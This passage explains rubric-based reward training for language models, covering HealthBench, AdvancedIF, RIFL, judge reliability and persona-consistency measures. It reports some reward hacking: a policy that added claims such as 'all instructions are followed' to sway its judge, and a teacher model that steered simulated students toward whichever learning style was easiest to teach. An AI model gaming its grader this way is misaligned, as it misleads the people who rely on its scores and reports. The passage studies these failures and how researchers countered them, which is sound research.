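"Rubrics as Rewards" tested its medical models on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the benchmark's roughly 48,000 criteria, each specific to one conversation and weighted by importance, and a judge model applies them. The paper tested its science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and averaged the scores over ten runs with the answer options in varying order.

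Gunjal and colleagues report that, with implicit aggregation, the rubric-trained models beat those trained on a direct score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 points would count as 31%. The fixed list did worse than the question-specific rubrics because it couldn't include the facts that a particular answer needed. The rubric-trained models had a small advantage over those trained by comparison with a reference answer.

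GPT-4o-mini graded responses both in training and on the HealthBench test. If it tends to give credit for a vague mention of a symptom, a policy could learn to make vague mentions and score higher on both. The competing models had the same judge, so part of this advantage cancels out, but not necessarily all of it. The GPQA-Diamond result is less vulnerable to this problem because it depends on choosing the correct option.

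The choice of test judge can greatly change the measured results. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a rubric-trained model gained 17.7 points on its rubrics and lost 8.2 on physicians' criteria when the test judge came from the same family as the training judge. With an outside judge, the gain was only 5.5 points and the loss was 28.1.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with weaker judges, and their results suggest that a rubric can make up for a judge's weakness, but not reliably. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, adding the rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%, close to the 27.9% reached with GPT-4o-mini and a rubric. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the score rose only from 24.9% to 25.0%.

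### How much the rubric adds to a reference answer

In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and trained on 3,500 others, for which physicians' rubrics were available:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Direct score | 23.9% |
| Score against a reference answer | 31.7% |
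| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics as Rewards says that even the weakest rubric method here "significantly surpasses" scoring against a reference. The difference is 0.3 points. In a companion comparison of models that wrote rubrics without references, rubrics from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.1%, lower than the score from reference-based scoring.

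Other results in the paper suggest how much such scores vary by chance. What appears to be the same setup, with o3-mini writing rubrics from reference answers, scored 35.9% in one table and 37.2% in another. A 0.3-point difference therefore means very little, as does the 1.1-point lead of model-written rubrics over physician-written ones.

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points to the direct score, giving it a rubric written without a reference answer added 8.1, and giving it a rubric based on one added 12.0. So either a reference answer or a rubric alone provides most of the benefit. A developer who already has good reference answers can expect about 4 more points from turning them into rubrics.

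The importance labels didn't help. Training without them produced a score of 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics. Keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference to the full rubrics' score, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes another model will make. Inconsistent wording of the pitfalls could also have contributed.

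### Splitting broad criteria and removing bad ones

A model-written rubric can be worse than none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of replies from JudgeBench, a benchmark that asks the judge to pick the better reply:

| What GPT-4o used | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9% |
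| Rubric written after seeing sample replies | 66.8% |
| Split and filtered rubric, equal weights | 70.0% |
| Split and filtered rubric, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% |

With rubrics written from the prompt alone, GPT-4o scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Shen and colleagues at Meta start instead from eight sample replies by strong models. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones. For example, "explains the treatment safely" might become one criterion about the starting dose and another about the danger of correcting too fast. The process repeats until the software has rejected 15 proposals, and the average rubric grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

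One filter removes proposed criteria that largely repeat existing ones. Another removes criteria that favor replies from the small model Llama3-8B over replies from GPT-4o, on the assumption that such criteria reward worse replies. This second filter needs no human labels, but it can discard a valid criterion when GPT-4o's reply omits something that Llama3-8B's reply includes.

The last step adjusts the weights. Suppose the judge picks between two replies by adding up weighted verdicts. Shen and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions,

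P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−(wᵀμ)² / (2·wᵀΣw))

where w contains the weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion points to the better reply, and Σ measures how much the criteria's errors vary and coincide. Adding useful criteria increases wᵀμ and lowers the bound. If their errors coincide, wᵀΣw also grows and cancels some of the benefit.

Estimating μ would require knowing which replies are better, but Σ can be estimated from unlabeled scores. Shen and colleagues therefore set w = Σ^(−1/2)·1, where 1 is a list of ones. For example, if three criteria have equal variance, and two have a correlation of 0.8 while the third is unrelated to either, the related pair get weights of about 0.75 each and the third gets 1. Two identical criteria would still get about 0.71 each, counting together as 1.4 criteria instead of one, so the filter for repeats is still needed.

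Shen and colleagues then used these rubrics to train two small models on 4,000 everyday prompts. The Qwen model's reward rose by about 160%, compared with 10–20% under earlier rubric methods, but these figures aren't directly comparable because each method measured progress with its own rubrics. On the hard portion of HealthBench, which is graded on physicians' criteria, the Qwen model's completeness improved by 12.5 points but its accuracy by only 5.5. Training with a long checklist may improve a model's coverage more than its accuracy.

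*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in a rubric by trying to satisfy it. One model writes a reply that meets every criterion. A second model, which isn't given the rubric, lists what the reply still lacks, and the relevant omissions become new criteria. Other steps search for flaws that the rubric doesn't cover, and remove criteria that an evasive reply could meet.

Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench questions and tested it on 500 others. Their rubrics led to a final score 4.5% higher than Shen and colleagues' rubrics did, and the advantage held under two other judges. Still, rankings of replies by their rubrics and by the physicians' had an average correlation of only 0.39 on HealthBench. They recommend that experts review every generated rubric. They also found that HealthBench's human-written answers don't score highly on its own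 criteria, so a rubric copied from such an answer may leave out much of what physicians want.

A rubric writer may need to do research before writing criteria for a research report. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the writer first gathers facts and common errors for each question. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) starts from the evidence and creates the question and rubric together, so that the rubric covers only what the question requires. Trained on 9,000 such examples, an 8-billion-parameter model performed about as well as earlier open research models with roughly one-thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning.

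Developers can also train the model that writes the rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) did this with reinforcement learning, and for research reports the resulting rubrics worked better as rewards than general human-written rubrics or rubrics from GPT-5. The model did not transfer well to HealthBench, where Tkachenko and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 with physicians' rubrics, or 0.28 when the model also received sample replies and reference material.

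### Why a plain sum discards information

A sum can give equal rewards to replies that fail in different ways, as it did to C and D in the museum example. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, also point out that a criterion's points express how much it should matter rather than how well it separates the rollouts in a group. In their tests, 52% to 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every rollout in a group. In a sum, such a criterion adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group average.

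Their remedy comes from educational testing, where item response theory estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Each reply has an unknown quality z, and each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability that the reply meets the criterion is

P(yes) = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When z equals b, the probability is one half. A high a makes the curve steep, so the criterion separates replies just below that quality from replies just above it. A small network predicts a and b from the question and the text of the criterion, and the software keeps updating the network with new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of z that best explains all of a reply's verdicts, combined with a prior assumption that z is normally distributed around 0.

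Suppose the bicarbonate rubric had only three criteria, each worth one point. Using the patient's data is easy (b = −1), applying the formula is of medium difficulty (b = 0), and explaining the partial dose is hard (b = 1). Let a = 1 for all three, and let the prior have a variance of 1:

| Reply | Patient's data | Formula | Partial dose | Sum | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | 2/3 | 0.34 |
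| B | no | yes | yes | 2/3 | 0.25 |

Reply A failed only the criterion that many decent replies fail. Reply B met that criterion but failed one that good replies nearly always meet, and in this model failing the easier criterion lowers the estimate more. Meeting another criterion always raises the estimate, so a reply can't gain by failing one on purpose.

Averaged over four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria when trained with the method than when trained with a plain sum. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run, so the evidence that the method produces better models is weak.

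The savings in judge requests and training time are clearer. The same model of difficulty predicts which criteria will be most informative about the current rollouts, so the judge can skip the others. Training with half the criteria scored within 0.1 points of ordinary training with full grading. On the medical and science datasets, it used 49% fewer judge requests, and each training step took about a quarter less time.

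Yazdani and colleagues assume that every criterion reflects a single underlying quality. A rubric that asks for both completeness and brevity doesn't fit this assumption, because improving one can harm the other. Their reward also ignores the points assigned to each criterion, so an expert can't make a safety criterion count for more by giving it more points. Differences between verdicts don't always reflect differences between replies, because the judge can be inconsistent. *RAR^2* separates stable differences from this inconsistency and uses the result to measure how reliable each criterion is.

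### What developers reported in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, reports that DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with "rubric-guided RL data" and a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. A generative reward model is a judge that reasons in text before it scores. The policy itself serves as this judge, and DeepSeek trains it to grade and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek says this requires only a small set of human annotations.

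This arrangement lets the judge improve along with the policy. It also means the model grades its own writing, and judges tend to favor their own writing. DeepSeek calls the scoring "highly robust", but the description of the method includes no sample rubric, weights or error rate. The rubric rewards affect the final model indirectly, because DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train specialist models for separate fields, then trains the final model to imitate them.

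*GLM-5* (2026), the report on another large Chinese model, divides the goals of general training into basic correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality. The reward combines fixed rules, learned scoring models and generative judges, because the learned models take little compute and score steadily but are easier to exploit. Shan and Shao list expressiveness, creativity and consistency over long dialogues among the criteria for chat and role-play data.

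*AgentOmnia* (2026) describes training a model that operates software tools. The developers combine general rubrics for conduct on any task with rubrics for particular tasks, and a router sends each rollout to fixed rules, a rubric or both. They found that judging had become a main bottleneck in training. They don't choose a judge by accuracy alone, because GRPO depends on the order of rollouts within a group. A judge can score every reply 0.2 too high without doing harm, but whenever it ranks a worse reply above a better one, it trains the model in the wrong direction.

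*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as "now a standard stage" of post-training. It adds that most published recipes mix many datasets, which makes it hard to tell what each contributed.

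## Instruction-following over many turns: Meta's AdvancedIF and RIFL

People often spread their instructions over a conversation. In an example from *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Meta, a user asks for 10 to 15 family-friendly songs, then rules out the Beatles, then requests a new list. The third reply should follow all of these instructions. The paper presents a rubric-based benchmark for such conversations and a training method, RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning), which turns the same kind of rubric into a reward.

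### Three groups of dialogues

AdvancedIF contains 1,645 dialogues:

| Group | Dialogues | Average turns | Average criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex single request | 402 | 1.00 | 7.44 |
| Context carried over | 736 | 7.69 | 6.08 |
| System-prompt rules | 507 | 11.21 | 9.81 |

Each request in the complex single-request group contains at least six instructions, for example about tone, length, format and words to avoid. In the carried-context group, the model needs something from earlier in the conversation, such as a standing rule, a detail the user mentioned in passing or a previous draft that the user wants changed. The third group tests whether the model follows rules in the system prompt, such as which language to answer in or how a voice assistant should phrase its replies.

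Human experts wrote all the prompts and rubrics. For a multi-turn dialogue, an expert chatted with a language model and then wrote a final message containing instructions. The dialogue entered the benchmark only if the model's reply to that message broke some of the instructions. The same expert wrote up to 20 yes-or-no criteria for the final reply, and other people reviewed them in several rounds. The experts avoided prompts that test factual knowledge, so the criteria measure whether a reply follows instructions and mostly do not measure whether it is true.

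A reply passes only if the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, finds that it meets every criterion. Of the models He and colleagues tested, GPT-5 did best, averaging 77.9% over the three groups. It passed 86.9% of the single requests, 73.9% of the dialogues that carry context from earlier turns, and 72.8% of the dialogues with system-prompt rules. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 74.7% and Claude 4 Sonnet 63.8%.

He and colleagues conclude that instructions are harder to follow over many turns. But the groups also differ in rubric length, and a longer rubric is harder to pass in full. If every rubric had its group's average length and GPT-5 met each criterion independently of the others, its scores would correspond to meeting about 98% of the criteria for single requests, 95% for carried context and 97% for system prompts. By this estimate, carried context is the hardest group, even though its rubrics are the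 shortest.

Forgetting may not be the main reason models fail to follow instructions over many turns. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations of four to ten user turns containing format rules that a program could check. Models followed a rule from the first message as often as one stated just before the final reply, and conversation length made no detectable difference. But the average share of tasks passed fell from 33.4% with one rule to 12.5% with three, although the share of individual rules followed hardly changed.

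In AdvancedIF's carried-context dialogues, the model has to keep following earlier rules and may also have to work out which earlier detail matters now, or which of several drafts the user means. In much longer conversations, forgetting could become a problem again. Xu and colleagues point to SEQUOR, a benchmark with 50-turn conversations, in which accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

### The hiking guide

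He and colleagues print one rubric together with an expert's verdicts. The user is revising a guide to hikes in the Ozarks, a highland region of the central United States. The rubric asks whether the reply:

1. recommends five to eight hikes
2. puts each trail's name in a header that is bold, italic and underlined
3. follows each header with one to three short paragraphs
4. orders the hikes from shortest to longest by average time
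5. gives the time at the end of each section
6. writes times in the form "Xhrs Xmins"
7. replaces two trails from the previous reply, the Bell Mountain Wilderness Loop and Devil's Den Trail, with different ones

The seventh criterion depends on an earlier turn, as did the one about Ines's name in the museum example. The judge can tell whether the replacement trails are new only by checking the old guide, so RIFL gives it the whole conversation.

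In the printed example, the expert answered "yes" to every criterion except the second, because the headers were bold but neither italic nor underlined. This reply would score 6/7, or 0.86, under a fractional reward and 0 under an all-or-nothing reward.

The rubric doesn't require the model to keep the other trails. A model could write an entirely new guide that meets all seven criteria, though the user apparently wanted only two sections replaced. It could also invent the times, as long as they are in the right order.

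### What final-turn grading misses

In AdvancedIF, the earlier replies in a dialogue are fixed text that another model wrote while chatting with the expert. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model continues that conversation, but not how it would have handled the earlier turns itself. If a model made a mistake in the second version of the hiking guide and the user corrected it in the third message, final-turn grading would still give the conversation full marks as long as the fourth reply was perfect.

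He et al. acknowledge this limitation and give as examples gradual drift away from an instruction, committing to an answer too early, and faulty edits along the way. A turn-level reward, which scores each reply separately, could catch such failures.

*ComplexIF* shows roughly how many criteria don't fit final-turn grading. Besides its format rules, it has a set of tasks modeled on AdvancedIF's. A language model wrote both the tasks and their 10,465 criteria. Xu and colleagues deleted 462 of these criteria because they concerned a particular earlier reply or every reply in the conversation, and the judge would grade only the last reply. The deletions left 17 tasks with no criteria.

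### A model that writes the rubrics

RIFL needed rubrics for roughly 10,000 training prompts. People wrote the prompts, but having experts write a rubric for each would have been slow and expensive, so He et al. fine-tuned Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to write them. They trained it on 20,000 to 30,000 other prompts that already had expert-written rubrics.

To test this rubric generator, they had a language model match the generated criteria with the experts' criteria for the same prompts. Precision is the share of generated criteria that the experts had also written, and recall is the share of the experts' criteria that the generator reproduced. The F1 score, which combines the two, rose from 0.639 before fine-tuning to 0.790 after.

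If precision and recall were both 0.79, a generated rubric of seven criteria would typically include one or two that no expert wrote and omit one or two that an expert did. An extra criterion may be sensible, but if it requires something the user didn't want, an all-or-nothing reward gives 0 to every reply without it. If a criterion is missing, the policy can ignore the corresponding instruction without losing reward.

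### A judge trained on expert verdicts

RIFL's early judge was Maverick with a suitable prompt. To improve it, He and colleagues had expert annotators answer "yes" or "no" to every criterion in each rubric and explain their answers.

The judge first learned to imitate the experts' gradings on about 5,000 prompts, then trained with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts. In this second stage, it wrote a justification and a verdict for each criterion, and its reward was the share of verdicts that agreed with the experts'. On the hiking guide, a judge that overlooked the missing italics but judged the other six criteria correctly would have earned 6/7. The judge's own reward was therefore fractional, although it would later give the policy an all-or-nothing reward.

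He and colleagues compared several judges with human experts on gradings that they had kept out of training:

| Judge | F1 for whole prompts | Accuracy per criterion | F1 for unmet criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick, untrained | 0.515 | 84.6% | 0.506 |
| Maverick after imitation | 0.656 | 83.6% | 0.535 |
| Maverick after both stages | 0.728 | 84.8% | 0.591 |
| o3-mini | 0.706 | 86.4% | 0.633 |
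| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.740 | 87.6% | 0.685 |

The first column is a strict measure, since a judge gets credit for a prompt only if all its verdicts on that prompt are correct. An earlier version of the *AdvancedIF* paper (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported 0.723 for o3-mini instead of 0.706. With either figure, the trained judge was about as good as o3-mini by this measure, though o3-mini was slightly better on individual criteria.

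Training barely changed the judge's accuracy per criterion, which rose from 84.6% to 84.8%, but it made the judge stricter. Together, the accuracy and F1 figures imply that, out of every 100 verdicts, the trained judge caught three or four more real failures than before but also rejected three or four more criteria that the reply had met. A stricter judge can help when its verdicts are used as a reward, because a policy can learn to exploit failures that the judge overlooks.

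### What these errors do to an all-or-nothing reward

The trained judge's accuracy per criterion gives a rough estimate of how often the rewards were wrong; subtracting the F1 of 0.728 from 1 does not. If half of the judge's mistakes were wrong rejections and half were wrong acceptances, it would reject about 9% of the criteria that a reply meets and accept about 41% of those the reply fails.

Suppose also that the mistakes were independent and that the rubric had seven criteria. A perfect reply would receive the reward only if the judge assessed all seven correctly, which has a probability of 0.907⁷, or about 50%. A reply that failed exactly one criterion would receive it if the judge missed that failure and accepted the other six, which has a probability of 0.41 × 0.907⁶, or about 23%. The reward would still favor the perfect reply. With ten criteria, close to the average for system-prompt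 dialogues, a perfect reply would receive the reward only about 38% of the time.

In practice, a judge's mistakes aren't independent, because a judge that misinterprets a criterion is likely to misinterpret it for every rollout. If it always answers "no", all the rollouts for that prompt get a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. If it always answers "yes", the criterion has no effect on training.

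### Results for Llama 4 Maverick

The policy was also Llama 4 Maverick. He and colleagues kept the judge fixed while training the policy, and used a different judge, o3-mini, to grade the final tests on AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge.

MultiChallenge is an older benchmark of 273 multi-turn conversations, each with its own rubric. It tests for mistakes such as forgetting an instruction or contradicting an earlier reply. IFEval uses programs to check simple format rules in single requests.

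| Test | Before RIFL | After RIFL |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, single requests | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvancedIF, carried context | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 42.4 | 51.5 |
| AdvancedIF, average | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 |

The improvement on AdvancedIF is large for a benchmark of this size and appears in all three groups. The gain on MultiChallenge amounts to about eight of 273 conversations. A score near 40% on that many conversations has a standard error of about three points, so chance could explain much of the gain. IFEval had little room for improvement. On two versions of Arena Hard, a test of general chat quality that compares replies in pairs, the win rate rose from 84.8% to 88.8% and from 30.9% to 31.7%, so the training didn't appear to make ordinary conversation worse. All these figures come from a single training run.

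### All-or-nothing or partial credit?

He and colleagues also trained Maverick with a fractional reward and with a hybrid, which averages the fractional and all-or-nothing rewards. They printed these AdvancedIF scores:

| Reward | Single requests | Carried context | System prompts | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
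| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The all-or-nothing reward has the highest average, and He and colleagues conclude that a strict reward works better, but two oddities in the table weaken this evidence.

The hybrid's three scores average 52.8, but the paper reports an average of 55.7. That is the same number as the hybrid's score for single requests, so one of the two may be a copying error. If the reported average is right, the score for single requests should be about 64.3, and the hybrid falls between the other two rewards, as He and colleagues say. If the individual scores are right, the hybrid did worst of the three. The version published at the ACL conference in July 2026 has the same numbers as the 2025 version.

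The fractional row is also surprising. It has the best score for carried context, 64.4 compared with 56.4 for all-or-nothing. But according to the same row, training made the model almost 11 points worse at single requests, where partial credit ought to be easiest to learn from. In every other row of this table, and for every model that He and colleagues tested, single requests score higher than carried context. Swapping the two fractional scores would restore this pattern without changing the average. He and colleagues don't comment on the printed numbers, which may be correct, but they are weak evidence that partial credit suits long conversations.

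If the numbers are correct, all-or-nothing leads by 4.5 points when each group counts equally, as in the printed averages, and by about 2 points when each dialogue counts equally. The second figure is lower because carried context is the largest group.

He and colleagues offer two explanations for the lead. First, AdvancedIF gives credit only for meeting every criterion, so the all-or-nothing reward trains for exactly what the test measures. Second, partial credit may be noisier because the judge makes mistakes on individual criteria. However, the all-or-nothing reward depends on the same verdicts. Under the assumptions of the earlier estimate, the fractional reward would score a perfect reply 0.07 higher on average than a reply with one fault, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. With the all-or-nothing reward, the difference would be 0.28 and the standard deviation about 0.46. The ratio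 of the difference to the standard deviation is roughly 0.6 in both cases, so the judge's noise alone probably doesn't explain the lead.

### Partial credit with longer rubrics

A fractional reward can clearly improve scores on AdvancedIF. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 900 single requests, with expert-written rubrics of 10 to 40 criteria. The reward was the share of criteria that GPT-5-mini judged to be met.

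| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, single requests | 34.1% | 40.1% |
| AdvancedIF, carried context | 28.8% | 35.9% |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 22.5% | 34.9% |
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| MultiChallenge, keeping to earlier instructions | 23.6% | 45.7% |

The training data contained no conversations, yet the model improved most at following instructions from earlier turns. Mehta and colleagues suggest that tracking 19 requirements in one long message, the median number in their rubrics, takes much the same skill as tracking requirements that accumulate over a conversation. This fits the finding in *ComplexIF* that the number of rules matters more than how long ago the user stated them. Mehta and colleagues haven't tested the explanation directly, and they too report only one training run.

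Mehta and colleagues describe AdvancedIF as an independent benchmark with different rubric authors, but it is less independent than that sounds. They work at Surge AI, and according to the 2025 version of the AdvancedIF paper, Surge's experts wrote the benchmark's prompts and rubrics. Even if different people wrote the two sets of rubrics, they may have followed similar company guidelines.

An all-or-nothing reward would have been useless for this model at the start, because it met only about 58% of the criteria in held-out rubrics. If it met each one independently, it would pass a 19-criterion rubric about three times in 100,000 attempts. Maverick passed half of AdvancedIF before training, so an all-or-nothing reward had plenty of successful replies to reinforce. The better rule probably depends on how often the model can pass a whole rubric. No one has compared the two rules on both short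 and long rubrics with the same model.

### A $12 training run

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment with AdvancedIF's own rubrics. The experiment was meant to show that scores from Autorubric, free software for grading with rubrics, can serve as rewards. It used only the 402 single-turn requests, 321 for training and 81 for validation, so it did not test long conversations.

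The policy was again a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and it generated eight rollouts per prompt. Gemini 3 Flash judged each criterion in a separate call, and the reward was the fractional score. The judge calls for fifty training steps cost about $12.

The average validation score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, and the number of perfect replies rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Replies also became a third shorter on average, so the model didn't satisfy more criteria simply by writing more. But Rao and Callison-Burch chose step 25 because it scored best of the ten checkpoints they measured, and they report the gain on the same 81 prompts, which makes it look larger than it would on new prompts. When they generated new replies and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the average rose only from 0.772 to 0.795, and the number of perfect replies from 25 to 26.

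The model got worse after step 25, and by step 45 its validation score had fallen to 0.629, well below where it started. The score on the training prompts fell too, so this was not reward hacking. Throughout, the policy stayed close to its original version and followed the required output format about as often as before, so a developer who watched only those two common warning signs would have missed the decline.

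### Replies that praise themselves

Early in RIFL's training, the policy learned to add statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, and the judge gave those replies higher scores than they deserved. Because the judge reads the reply as part of its prompt, a confident claim of success can influence its verdicts.

In one printed example, a teacher asks for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class. After each joke, the policy adds a note explaining which requirements the joke meets. It then states that the whole set complies, revises one joke, prints the set again and repeats its notes until the text breaks off. The teacher would have to search through all this to find the jokes.

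He and colleagues responded by adding two criteria to every rubric. The reply must be clean, without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and it must be complete, with no cut-off last sentence. Under an all-or-nothing reward, failing either criterion reduces the reward to 0. Under a fractional reward with seven other criteria, failing one would remove only a ninth of the reward, and a policy might well make up for that if its self-praise led the judge to pass it on two other criteria.

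He and colleagues say the two criteria solved the problem, and the new jokes come without commentary. However, they support this only with printed examples and didn't count how often self-praise occurred before and after the change. They leave it to future work to measure how often the judge wrongly approved replies during training.

Training the judge on expert verdicts also helped. Another example asks for a dragon-themed birthday invitation with only five exclamation points. With the untrained judge, the policy writes an invitation, counts the exclamation points in its reply and rewrites the text repeatedly. With the trained judge, it writes a single invitation that looks much better but still contains ten exclamation points, an error that a one-line program could have caught.

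### Does a longer conversation make judging harder?

In a long dialogue, a judge has more to read and must match a criterion to the right earlier message. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on whether this lowers the judge's accuracy. It tests judges on 3,486 individual verdicts, nearly two-thirds of them based on AdvancedIF dialogues. Several strong models determined the reference verdicts, which agreed with human annotators in 85% of a sample.

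The results below are for the harder part of the test. Balanced accuracy averages a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria, so guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Single request | Multi-turn | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 71.9% | 72.3% | 70.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% | 82.3% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.6% | 87.8% | 78.9% |

All three judges did slightly better on multi-turn dialogues than on single requests. Pan and colleagues suggest that the conversation history may give a judge extra clues. System-prompt dialogues, which are the longest in AdvancedIF, were a little harder than single requests. Length could still have a modest effect that these figures don't show, because the groups contain different criteria and Pan and colleagues didn't break the results down by number of turns.

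Whether the judge graded the criteria separately or all at once made a larger difference. When GPT-4.1 graded each criterion in a separate call and reasoned before answering, its balanced accuracy on multi-turn dialogues was 83.5%. When it graded the whole rubric at once, accuracy dropped to 57.9%. The drop was smaller for single requests (82.9% to 69.6%) and smallest for system prompts (81.5% to 79.7%). RIFL's judge grades the whole rubric at once, as does o3-mini when it scores AdvancedIF.

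The true gap is probably smaller, because the test was built from criteria that are difficult to judge as part of a whole rubric. Pan and colleagues had four models grade whole rubrics and kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. They then derived the correct answers from separate gradings of each criterion.

Scores also depend on the choice of judge. Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-120b grade the same replies to the tasks they had modeled on AdvancedIF. On average, a model scored 7.1 points higher with its most lenient judge than with its strictest. This makes AdvancedIF scores from different sources hard to compare. For instance, LLM Stats' *AdvancedIF Leaderboard* lists Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 at 85.0%, 7.1 points above the result He and colleagues reported for GPT-5, but a change of judge could produce a difference of that size.

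The three judges still ranked the 14 models almost identically, because disagreements over single criteria largely cancel out over thousands of verdicts. Disagreements have much less chance to cancel out during training, where GRPO compares only a handful of replies to each prompt. Even the two judges that agreed most often gave different verdicts on about one criterion in 18.

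## Persona and conversational style: simulated users and Kimi K2

Criteria about personality and tone leave more to the judge's interpretation than most of AdvancedIF's criteria. A judge can search a hiking guide for the name of a trail the user wanted removed, but to decide whether a reply sounds like a depressed patient or a tactful assistant, it needs some idea of how such a person talks. Training will push the policy toward that idea even if it is wrong.

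*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to play people instead of assisting them. Researchers use such simulated users to train and test chatbots when real users are too few or too expensive. But the simulations drift out of character. For example, a simulated depressed patient may become cheerful after a single exchange. In earlier work, a teacher model in training could persuade its simulated students to adopt whichever learning style was easiest to teach, which raised its reward without making it a better teacher.

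Abdulhai and colleagues covered three roles: a chat partner with a detailed life story, a student with one of 27 learning styles, and a therapy patient with a condition such as social anxiety. Another model, which stayed fixed during training, played the other side of the conversation.

### Three measures of staying in character

Nobody writes a separate rubric for these conversations. The persona description itself serves as the criterion, and a judge, Llama 3.1 70B, decides whether each reply is consistent with it. Let J(x, y) be 1 if the judge finds y consistent with x, and 0 if not. For a persona P and replies r₁ to r_T, persona consistency (the paper's "prompt-to-line consistency") is

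C_persona = (1/T) · Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

Line-to-line consistency compares each reply with all the earlier ones:

C_line = (1/(T − 1)) · Σₜ₌₂ᵀ minᵢ₍ᵢ<ₜ₎ J(rᵢ, rₜ)

Because of the minimum, a reply scores 0 if it conflicts with even one earlier reply. The last measure uses K diagnostic questions about the persona:

C_Q&A = (1/(TK)) · Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜ,ₖ)

Here aₖ is the correct answer to question k according to the persona, and âₜ,ₖ is the answer the model gives after t replies. The judge writes five multiple-choice questions for each persona.

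Suppose the persona describes a retired nurse who avoids crowds but doesn't mention her family. Over ten replies, she mentions her brother in reply 2 and calls herself an only child in reply 7. Neither statement contradicts the persona, so her persona consistency is 10/10, or 1. Line-to-line consistency has nine terms, one for each reply after the first. Only the term for reply 7 is 0, so the score is 8/9. If the diagnostic questions are about nursing and crowds, she can answer them all correctly and score 1 on those too.

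Measuring line-to-line consistency by comparing every pair of lines would take 45 comparisons for ten replies. Abdulhai and colleagues instead give the judge the conversation so far and ask which earlier lines conflict with the new one, which takes nine calls. Persona consistency takes ten calls. The diagnostic questions take the most work, with 50 answers to generate and 50 to grade.

Each measure also misses some failures. The model receives its persona description again before it answers a diagnostic question, so it can look up the answer even if it has drifted from the persona. Line-to-line consistency can be high when a model invents a different life and sticks to it. As a chat partner, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.992 for line-to-line consistency before training but only 0.619 for persona consistency. In one printed conversation, a model assigned the persona of a Wisconsin man who works for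 a brewery claims to come from the Pacific Northwest and work in search and rescue, then tells stories about his rescues.

Persona consistency has the opposite problem, because the judge sees each line without the rest of the conversation. When the same man later describes five years at his non-profit, the judge rates the line as consistent because it fits his love of nature. It can't tell that this is the search-and-rescue job he doesn't have, since that is clear only from the earlier replies.

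### A separate reward for every reply

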